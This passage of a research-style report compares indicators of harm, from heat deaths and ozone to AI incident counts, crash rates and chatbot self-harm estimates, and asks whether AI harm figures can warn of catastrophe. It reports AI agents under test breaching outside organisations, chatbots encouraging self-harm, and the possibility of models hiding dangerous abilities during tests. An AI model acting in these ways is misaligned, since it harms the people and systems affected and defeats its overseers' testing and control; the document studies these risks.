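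The concentration of carbon dioxide has not stabilised. It rose by less than 1 part per million a year in the 1960s and by about 2.6 a year between 2015 and 2024. Emissions might have grown faster without the treaties, so this rise doesn't prove that the treaties achieved nothing. In 2025, the UN's environment programme projected about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, down from 3°C to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Some of that improvement comes from cheaper solar and wind power, which governments had subsidised for many reasons.

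The curve is also a poor way to tell whether a policy is working. Suppose the world cuts its emissions by 5 percent, roughly what happened when the pandemic closed offices and airports in 2020. If the concentration would otherwise have grown by 2.5 parts per million that year, it still grows by about 2.4 and reaches another record. Ordinary variation in how much carbon forests and oceans absorb can be several times larger than the reduction from the emissions cut.

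### Turning emissions into estimated deaths

Researchers have begun to link this cause-showing record to a measure of harm. In July 2025, a team from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that about 2,300 people had died from heat in 12 European cities between 23 June and 2 July, and that about 1,500 of them would not have died without human-caused warming.

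The researchers did not count bodies or identify 1,500 individuals. They began with weather records and estimated how hot the same ten days would have been in a climate 1.3°C cooler, the world's average temperature before industry warmed it. In most of the cities, the answer was 2°C to 4°C cooler. They then used earlier studies of how daily deaths in each city change with temperature. In simplified form, the calculation for one day is:

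deaths due to warming = B × [R(T) − R(T − w)]

B is the expected number of deaths in the city at its safest temperature, T is the actual temperature and w is how much of T is due to warming. R is the relative risk of death, so R = 1.3 means 30 percent more deaths than at the safest temperature. Suppose B is 100 deaths a day, and R is 1.3 on the actual day but would have been 1.1 without the warming. Heat then causes 30 deaths instead of 10, so 20 are due to warming. Risk rises steeply at high temperatures, which is how a few degrees could nearly triple the estimated toll.

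The researchers published about a week after the heatwave, before most official death statistics were available. This nearly removes the reporting lag that misled people in Miami-Dade, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the model. If a city has installed air conditioning or opened cooling centres since the earlier studies, the estimate will be too high. The researchers used published methods but had not yet put the estimate through peer review. The estimate also covers only summer heat. Cold kills more people than heat in Europe, and warming prevents some of those deaths, so the 1,500 is not a net figure for the year.

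*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) goes a step further and estimates that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one additional death by 2100 if emissions continued on a high path. That is about what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes. The estimate is very uncertain. At the low end of the range, extra emissions would slightly reduce deaths, because milder winters would save more people than hotter summers killed.

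Such estimates show courts and voters a loss and link it to its cause, which the Mauna Loa curve does not. They don't change the cost of the remedy or give any one country more control over global emissions. Nobody has yet shown that they lead to stricter policy. Researchers could test this by comparing how support for climate measures changes in cities that receive a prompt estimate after a heatwave and in similar cities that don't.

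### What three cases can establish

A few cases can refute a claim about what governments always need before they act. The United States banned CFC aerosols in 1978 although no damage had been measured, so visible harm isn't necessary for action. Governments have watched carbon dioxide rise for more than six decades, so a reliable and widely accepted measure of the cause isn't sufficient. The decline in warheads since 1986 shows that governments can greatly reduce a cause before the harm they fear occurs, though by then they had lived with the danger for a generation.

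The cases can't show how much difference a harm-showing indicator makes. Ozone loss and fallout were both easy to picture, but both also had relatively cheap remedies. Industry could replace CFCs, and armies could move nuclear tests underground. For most of the period since 1958, carbon dioxide had neither a vivid measure of harm nor a cheap remedy. The difference in outcomes therefore fits the first and third views equally well, and adding more famous successes and failures might not show which fits better.

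A better test would be a danger with visible harm and an expensive remedy, or one with no visible harm and a cheap remedy. The aerosol ban is an example of governments acting in the second case. Climate change might have become an example of the first now that researchers publish death estimates within days, but solar power has become much cheaper over the same years. If governments now cut emissions quickly, it will be hard to know whether the death estimates or cheaper solar power led them to do so.

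Historians can also study only the indicators that somebody started recording in time. The ozone readings at Halley Bay and the carbon dioxide readings on Mauna Loa both began around the International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958, a worldwide programme of Earth research. Neither began in order to monitor a treaty, and the Halley Bay scientists had been measuring ozone for more than 25 years before their figures alarmed anyone.

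## Which AI quantities show harm today

Researchers have good records of what AI systems can do but much poorer records of the harm those systems have caused people. They have scored the abilities of leading systems for years, with stated methods and error margins. Most figures on harm come from news reports, court filings and complaints.

### Time horizons, capability scores and computing power

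METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes one of the best-known capability charts. It plots each system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve, roughly of this form:

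chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, which is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A system usually finishes tasks that take a person two hours several times faster than the person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works alone for two hours.

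The last model METR added to the chart, in May 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Globaia, a website that charts global trends, puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and many newer models have no published horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

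The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Globaia's chart for November 2026 shows a record score of 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models, so a model's score can change by a few points from month to month.

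Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. Globaia reports that it has grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020 for the leading models, which works out at between four and five times a year. (The site also gives a doubling time of nine months, which would mean only 2.5 times a year.)

All three are cause-showing indicators. They can rise without anyone being harmed, since a model could set a record on each of them before it had any users. They are also weaker indicators of harm than the carbon dioxide curve. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet wherever it is emitted, while a more capable AI system may do more harm or less, depending on who uses it and what safeguards it has, and may also do a great deal of good. Training compute does have an advantage for regulators, because developers decide how much to use and a rule could limit it directly.

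### The case for measuring effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that test scores are a poor guide to AI's effects. After researchers invent a method, companies still have to build products with it, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each step takes time and can fail. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, so the score shows little about how well the model would practise law.

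Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research which found that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They want governments to collect evidence on how people use AI and how it fails, including through incident reports.

Their argument depends on effects arriving slowly. If capability spreads into use within months, harm figures will lag behind the risk, as death counts did in the pandemic. At a doubling time of 129 days, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year, so a harm figure that arrives a year late may describe much weaker systems than those then in use. Harm may not grow as fast as time horizons, and nobody has established how the two are related. Researchers would need a reliable measure of harm to compare with capability scores.

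### Five tests for a measure of AI harm

A number could fail as a measure of AI harm for several reasons, and five tests cover the main ones.

1. **Loss.** Has someone already lost something they value?
2. **AI's role.** Has anyone established that AI contributed?
3. **Count.** Does someone collect the figure regularly, and does it include most cases?
4. **Exposure.** Does anyone know how many opportunities for harm there were?
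5. **Independence from the media.** Would the figure stay the same if journalists lost interest in AI?

Deaths from COVID-19 in a rich country would do fairly well on all five, apart from delays in reporting. Few AI figures come close.

### Totals of AI incidents

The press often cites three counts of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports from volunteers, held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to sort news articles. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

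These totals rise for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it on. The database's maintainers then have to pick up the report and decide that it fits the definition of an incident. If half the cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would enter the database. If journalists then became keener and one filter let through three-quarters of cases instead of half, the total would rise by 50 percent with no change in harm. By comparison, the AI Index total grew by about 55 percent in each of the last two years.

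Most of these reports come from outside the companies. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases, removed duplicates and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They could check 1,901 of these against the companies' official filings to investors, and the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of them.

What counts as one incident is also unclear. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but after they removed duplicates and general articles on the subject, three cases remained, involving four people. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, a single entry can cover a huge number of victims. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many people had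 lost money to deepfake investment scams, and the estimate for the 21 matching entries from 2025 was between 23 and 970,166.

An incident total also gives a death and a biased advertisement the same weight. Scoring incidents by severity would help, but *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the database's curators often rate the same incident differently. The paper proposes ranking harms by severity instead, which doesn't require people to agree on exact scores.

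The totals are probably far too low, especially for slow or hidden harm. A credit-scoring system that wrongly penalises people in certain postcodes may never produce a news story. Williams and Scurrell call the totals severe underestimates and report that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use. Only 9 percent of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release.

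### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

A death is a clearer loss than an "incident". Several families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025 alleged four deaths. Nobody keeps an official count of such allegations, and one could miss deaths where the family didn't sue.

A chatbot's role in a suicide is hard to establish. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, so many people who die by suicide will have used one whether or not it contributed. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages suicide is much stronger evidence than use alone, but a court would still have to decide what the person would have done without that encouragement. The parties often settle before a court decides. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits over harm to teenagers,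 which ended those cases without a finding on cause.

### Reports of child-abuse imagery

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports from technology companies in the United States, recorded about 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data it planned to use for training AI. These images are evidence of terrible harm to children, but AI didn't produce them, so the increase in reports doesn't show a similar increase in AI-generated abuse.

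Most of that rise therefore reflects how much material one company checked. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts examine the material themselves, gives better evidence about AI's role. It identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Those are only the videos its analysts found, and no one knows what share of the total they represent.

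### Money lost to fraud

Fraud victims in the United States can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which publishes totals in a yearly report. Mengesha and colleagues report that the 2025 edition was the first with a section on AI. About 4,400 investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million out of $8.65 billion for all investment fraud.

The AI-linked figure of $632 million depends heavily on what counts as AI fraud. It is probably too low, because victims often can't tell whether a message or video came from an AI system. The FBI associates AI-generated media with one large category, in which a fraudster wins the victim's trust and then proposes a cryptocurrency investment. That category accounted for $7.28 billion. Counting all of it as AI fraud would give a total more than eleven times as high, but would include many frauds that involved no AI.

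Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8 percent of consumer fraud victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. If that rate still holds, the FBI hears from about one victim in twenty. Exposure is even harder to measure, because that would require counting every fraudulent message, including those people ignored. Mengesha and colleagues consider using the number of American adults online, roughly 249 million, but that number has hardly changed since 2023. Dividing by it would make every rise in fraud look like a rise in harm per exposure, even if scammers had only made more attempts.

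### Young workers in exposed jobs

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from a large payroll company to follow workers aged 22 to 25. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of peers. Neither journalists nor AI companies can influence payroll records, which also cover people who do not know that AI affected their prospects.

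AI's role is disputed, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The economists try to remove such effects by comparing exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm. If a company cuts all hiring because borrowing has become expensive, hiring should fall about equally in both groups. The comparison can't rule out another cause that mainly affects exposed jobs, such as a slump in demand for junior programmers. Calling a worker "exposed" is also a judgement about which tasks AI could do, and doesn't show that the employer used AI to do them.

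### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best harm record of any AI system. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, if the crash involved injury or certain kinds of damage. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that driverless vehicles covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025:

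- 2024: 537 / 57 = 9.4 crashes per million miles
- 2025: 1,021 / 187 = about 5.4 crashes per million miles

Reported crashes almost doubled while the crash rate fell by about 42 percent.

The mileage for 2025 is uncertain. Only Waymo, the largest operator, had published recent figures, so Mengesha and colleagues divided its total of about 170 million miles by its estimated share of the industry. They averaged two sources' estimates of that share, 49 percent and 68 percent. Using 68 percent gives only about 137 million miles for the industry in 2025, or 7.5 crashes per million miles, while using 49 percent gives 4.4 crashes per million. The rate fell in either case, but part of the fall may be because the regulator loosened its reporting rules in June 2025.

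The reports don't show who was at fault or how human drivers would have fared. In 2025, Waymo researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles. They found that the company's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The researchers work for the company, but outsiders can check the crash data they used. Deaths alone are still too rare for such a comparison. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only two or three deaths over the 187 million miles of 2025. Hopkins identified the same problem at industrial sites, where too few people die to produce a meaningful rate.

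If the comparison is right, each mile driven by a driverless car instead of a human reduces overall harm, even though the crash total rises with every car added. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract the harm AI prevents, but none of the other figures does this.

### Intrusions by AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions on its own, usually by operating software. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests since April. In one breach, harmful software ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, bringing the two companies' total to at least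 five.

AI's role is clearer here than for any other candidate, because the developers could examine records of what their agents did. The organisations lost control over who could enter their systems, which is a real harm, though much smaller than a death. But five events are too few to show a trend, and the public knows of them mainly because the companies investigated and chose to disclose them. Other companies may have had intrusions they missed or kept quiet.

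Nobody has published the total number of agents at work either, so we can't tell from the five intrusions whether agents became more dangerous or companies ran more of them. Anthropic has given some figures for its own research. According to Globaia, about 30,000 agents were at work at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000 before it could run. If each decision counts as an action, the monitor blocked more than 21,000 actions that month. Most of them may have been harmless, so the figure measures how often the monitor blocked an action, not how often anyone suffered a loss.

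Records of attacks by humans using AI are even less useful. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the data breaches that AI-assisted attacks caused at large financial companies. The best available source, a yearly report by Verizon, recorded 117 breaches at large financial companies in one year and 50 the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large companies probably reflects changes in who supplied Verizon with data. The report also doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so Mengesha and colleagues declined to name a trend.

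### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Latest figure | Loss | AI's role | Count | Exposure | Independent of media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident totals | 362 in 2025 (AI Index) | Usually | Often only alleged | Regular, but misses most cases | Unknown | No |
| Deaths alleged in chatbot lawsuits | Four in seven suits filed in November 2025; no official total | Yes | Disputed | No | Rough estimates | No |
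| AI-linked reports of child-abuse imagery | More than 1 million in 2025 | Yes, but mostly from older abuse | Weak for most reports | Regular, but depends on who scans | Unknown | Mostly |
| AI-linked investment fraud | $632 million in 2025 | Yes | Based on complaints | Regular, but most victims don't complain | Unknown | Mostly |
| Employment gap for young workers | 19 percent in August 2026 | Yes | Disputed | Regular | Estimated from job tasks | Yes |
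| Driverless car crashes | About 5.4 per million miles in 2025 | Yes, often minor | System was on; fault not established | Regular and nearly complete | Good estimates | Yes |
| Intrusions by AI agents | At least five disclosed by September 2026 | Yes | Well established | No | Unknown | Partly |

Only the crash rate does well on all five tests. Road crashes are sudden and physical, miles are a natural unit of exposure, and a regulator ordered companies to report crashes while few of the cars were on the road. But the crash rate covers a small and specialised part of AI. The capability charts at the start of this section measure general-purpose models, which have no harm figure of similar quality.

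### An estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to build a better figure for one harm from general-purpose models. They asked how often American users discussed suicidal thoughts or self-harm with a chatbot, and in how many of those conversations the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. They began with a simple identity:

harm = exposure × harm per exposure

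The same relation holds for changes from one year to the next, so:

change in harm per exposure = change in harm / change in exposure

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Bad responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |

Harm per exposure fell by 44 percent, but total harm rose by two-thirds. If chatbots had kept giving bad responses 60 percent of the time, the 12 million conversations in 2025 would have produced 7.2 million bad responses, so the improvement prevented about 3.2 million. A newspaper reporting that harm was rising and a company reporting that its chatbots were becoming safer could both be accurate.

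In the terms used for strontium-90 in children's teeth, the estimate falls between a measure of cause and a measure of harm. It shows that a chatbot responded badly to somebody at a dangerous moment, but not whether that person was injured as a result. Some users will have ignored the response, and others may have got help elsewhere.

#### Where the numbers came from

No public source gives the number of relevant conversations or the share of bad responses, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated both from partial data. They estimated that American weekly users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied the two to get the number of relevant conversations. They based the share of bad responses on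 OpenAI's own tests of successive models, taking it to be about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- OpenAI's rates apply to every company's chatbots, although OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80 percent to 60 percent over the two years.
- The 0.15 percent, which OpenAI reported in October 2025, holds for the whole period.
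- Chatbots respond in ordinary conversations as they did in OpenAI's tests, which used "challenging" ones.
- The 60 percent rate also holds for the first months of 2024, for which OpenAI gave no figures.
- People used the default model, and each user who raised the subject had one such conversation a week.
- Adults and teenagers receive similar responses, although most of the prominent cases of suicide involve teenagers.

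If the true share of users were 0.3 percent instead of 0.15 percent, exposure and harm would double in both years, but harm per exposure would not change. The fall depends almost entirely on the drop in bad responses after July 2025, which OpenAI measured on its own product. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the true fall was smaller.

Yearly totals also don't show when the change happened. On the same assumptions, there were about 130,000 bad responses in January 2024 and several hundred thousand a month by July 2025. By December 2025 the number had fallen back to about 126,000, though chatbots had seven times as many users as in January 2024. Total harm was therefore higher in 2025 than in 2024, but was no longer rising by the end of 2025. These monthly figures are as uncertain as the yearly ones.

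For this harm, at least, capability scores rose as the rate of harm fell. Epoch AI's table gives 129 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before August 2025, and 150 for GPT-5, which replaced it and gave far fewer bad responses.

#### How likely each conclusion is

Mengesha and colleagues sort trends into four classes by whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling, with a fifth class for cases where the data are inconclusive. To allow for error, they treat each estimate as the middle of a range. For chatbots, they assume the true harm figures are probably within a factor of 2 of their estimates and the exposure figures within a factor of 1.5. For driverless cars, they use the same factor for exposure but only 1.1 for harm, because the crash counts come from official reports. They then draw many random values from these ranges and see which class each draw falls into. They also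 lower the probabilities of the four classes when a trend's direction varies between draws.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Chatbots and self-harm | Driverless crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | 58.6% | 91% |
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | About 0 | About 0 |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | About 0 | About 0 |
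| Unclassifiable | Unclear | Unclear | 31.6% | 6.9% |

The chatbot result is much less certain than the single figure of 44 percent suggests. Across the ranges given for chatbots, harm per exposure could have fallen by about 80 percent or risen by about 70 percent. But the method draws the harm and exposure figures independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a rate of bad responses. An error in the number of conversations would therefore affect both figures and cancel out in the ratio. The remaining uncertainty is about OpenAI's test results and how well they apply elsewhere, and the ranges are only the researchers' rough judgement of that.

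OpenAI could remove much of the guesswork by publishing monthly figures for the number of relevant conversations and the share of bad responses in a random sample. Other companies could publish the same figures using a common definition.

### What reporting laws will make public

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could supply better figures, but most of the reports will go to officials and stay there.

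| Jurisdiction | Who must report | What they must report | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems; providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Authorities need not publish or combine the reports |
| California | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control | A yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 |
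| New York, from 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | Similar events | Individual reports need not be public |
| Illinois, as of May 2026 | Nobody | No AI-specific duty | Nothing |

In the European Union, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Lawmakers have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, which delays many of the reports.

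Most of the harms in this section fall below the thresholds set by California and New York. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One teenager's suicide would not qualify, even with strong evidence against the chatbot. California's rule on loss of control covers incidents that cause death or injury, so an intrusion by an AI agent that hurt nobody might not qualify either.

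A separate California law on companion chatbots may produce more useful numbers. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service, and the state must publish the data. A referral is a sign that someone was in danger, so the figures would measure exposure better than they measure harm. They would also rise if a company became more careful to refer users. Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy in 2025, but that law doesn't create a count of incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no jurisdiction other than the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports in May 2026.

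Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose serious risks to their business in public filings. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with 1,901 incidents. In half the cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67 percent of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2 percent of those that damaged public information, democracy or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Google's parent company had warned investors about the type of risk behind the first incident but not the second.

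## Whether harm figures can warn of an AI catastrophe

The AI harms that researchers can count today, such as fraud, car crashes and bad advice from chatbots, are fairly common and usually affect a few people at a time. The catastrophes that worry many researchers would be rare and of a different kind: a pandemic started with an AI system's help, an attack that cut off a country's power or water, or AI systems that people could no longer control. None of these has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate for them.

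Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent. Five years without a catastrophe are 95 percent likely if the first expert is right and 99.5 percent likely if the second is, so those years give almost no reason to prefer the lower estimate.

A count of ordinary harms could still serve as a warning if those harms shared causes with the catastrophe and became more frequent as it approached. BP once assumed such a link between minor injuries and explosions.

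### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, examined safety management at the company's five American refineries. It found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates among its workers for evidence that its plants were under control.

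Like Hopkins, the panel separated everyday injuries from process accidents, which begin with leaks, corrosion or excess pressure and can kill many workers and nearby residents. A company can reduce falls by installing better handrails while a pipe remains corroded. The panel also found that the refineries did not always inspect equipment, maintain critical alarms or investigate near misses on time. Records of that work would have been a better guide to the danger of an explosion than the injury rate.

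BP had instructed the panel not to look for the causes of the explosion, so its report doesn't establish that the misread injury rates led to the deaths. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the causes, blamed failings at all levels of the company and told BP to adopt new safety indicators. Texas City had also had two other fatal incidents in 2004, so its harm record wasn't entirely reassuring.

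AI incident totals would mislead people in the same way under three conditions:

1. Common incidents and catastrophes have mostly separate causes. This is plausible for deepfake scams, which need only a cheap video tool and a trusting victim. It is less plausible for the 2026 intrusions by AI agents, because the same weak isolation and monitoring could allow something much worse.
2. Companies or officials treat a low or falling figure as evidence about catastrophe. The incident totals are rising, so nobody can take comfort from them now. A company could, however, point to a falling rate of bad chatbot responses as proof that its models were safe in general.
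3. Safeguards against catastrophe weaken, or fail to keep up with more capable systems, while the visible figure improves. No public series would show whether this is happening.

A rise in harm can also be misread as a warning of catastrophe. If deepfake scams double in a year, harm has increased, but that doesn't show that a catastrophe has become more likely.

### The argument that no clear warning will come

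Some researchers expect no unmistakable warning of any kind. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

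Yudkowsky argued that no sign of approaching AGI could do the same, because sceptics could always explain it away. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that AI had progressed, but also that a computer could play chess with narrow methods. He also thought experts would give little warning. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one.

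Yudkowsky's evidence about AI researchers' own forecasts is weaker. In a survey of 352 researchers, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation within 121 years, but every task within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the researchers were guessing. One reader replied that the people asked about occupations had first given dates for several individual jobs, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent.

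Much of Yudkowsky's reasoning about signs of capability also applies to harm. People already dispute whether AI caused a particular suicide or a fall in hiring. An intrusion by a developer's AI agents is harder to dispute because the developer's records show what the agents did, but people can still disagree about whether it makes a larger disaster more likely.

His conclusion that people will therefore wait too long is less certain. The United States banned most CFC aerosols while scientists were still arguing about the ozone layer, so governments can act without an alarm that everyone accepts. Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. In principle, governments could choose a sign in advance and rehearse their response. Yudkowsky doubted that any two people would propose the same sign. He also expected institutions that had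 ignored a large danger to mishandle the next sign of it, a pattern he called the "law of continued failure".

### The argument that smaller disasters will come first

In many fields, small accidents are far more common than large ones. If AI disasters ten times as deadly were ten times as rare, a disaster killing between 1,000 and 10,000 people would have a 90 percent chance of happening before the first one that killed more than 10,000. The chance of an earlier disaster that killed at least 100 would be 99 percent. Governments would then probably have some warning, and they have often responded to disasters, as the US Congress did after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

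*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of an AI model that is very useful for fraud. Early cases might lead banks to spend more on detecting fraud, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and the banks could then limit the damage before it became too great.

But Karnofsky uses fraud as an example of a danger that does not need costly preparation. He is mainly concerned with capabilities that could cause enormous damage even if people responded once they saw what a model could do, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

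The calculation above also assumes that small and large disasters come from the same process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why AI companies may not be able to learn from accidents as airlines and nuclear operators did. The first serious harm might be global or irreversible, and a model's abilities might improve before anyone built adequate safeguards. An AI system might also hide dangerous abilities during tests. If it behaved well until it could cause a large disaster, there would be no small ones to learn from.

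### What a warning shot would have to do

People who work on AI policy use the term "warning shot" for a harmful event that leads governments to prevent a worse one. To do so, the event would have to meet eight conditions:

1. It is plausible enough to happen.
2. It comes early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
3. It is visceral, so that people feel its effects or can easily imagine them.
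4. It is sudden, because people get used to gradual change.
5. It surprises people enough to change their minds.
6. People blame AI for it, whether or not they are right to.
7. It turns people against further AI development and doesn't make them want more AI.
8. A workable policy is ready, and people in a position to promote it want to do so.

Several of these resemble Birkland's definition of a focusing event and The Option Space's conditions for treaties. The seventh is less familiar. The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 shocked Americans, and Congress responded within a year by greatly increasing funding for science education. A frightening demonstration of another country's AI could likewise lead a government to speed up its own programme.

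A pandemic that began with AI's help would be sudden and visceral, but people might never blame AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that a chatbot had helped someone design a virus would be even harder. An AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations, or the culprit might have divided the work among several accounts. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop vaccines.

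An attack on power or water supplies might be easier to connect with AI, for example if the attackers had written code faster than people could. The public reaction would depend on how much the attack disrupted daily life. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people abroad remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, damaged no equipment, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying and prompted a White House response. After years of such attacks, another might not surprise anyone, and AI companies could argue that defenders needed better AI.

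A single event seems unlikely to meet all eight conditions for a successful warning, but there could be several events, and only one would need to succeed. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, an event would meet all eight 17 percent of the time (0.8^8). With five independent events, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 60 percent. That figure may be too high, because each failed warning would make the next one less surprising.

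### How nuclear regulators score near-disasters

Nuclear regulators study precursors, which are events that remove some of the barriers against a catastrophe, so they can learn from operating reactors without waiting for a meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began its precursor programme in 1979. A review group had recommended such work in September 1978, six months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

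NRC staff start with inspection findings and the reports that operators file after unusual events. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 such reports for 2024. Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24.

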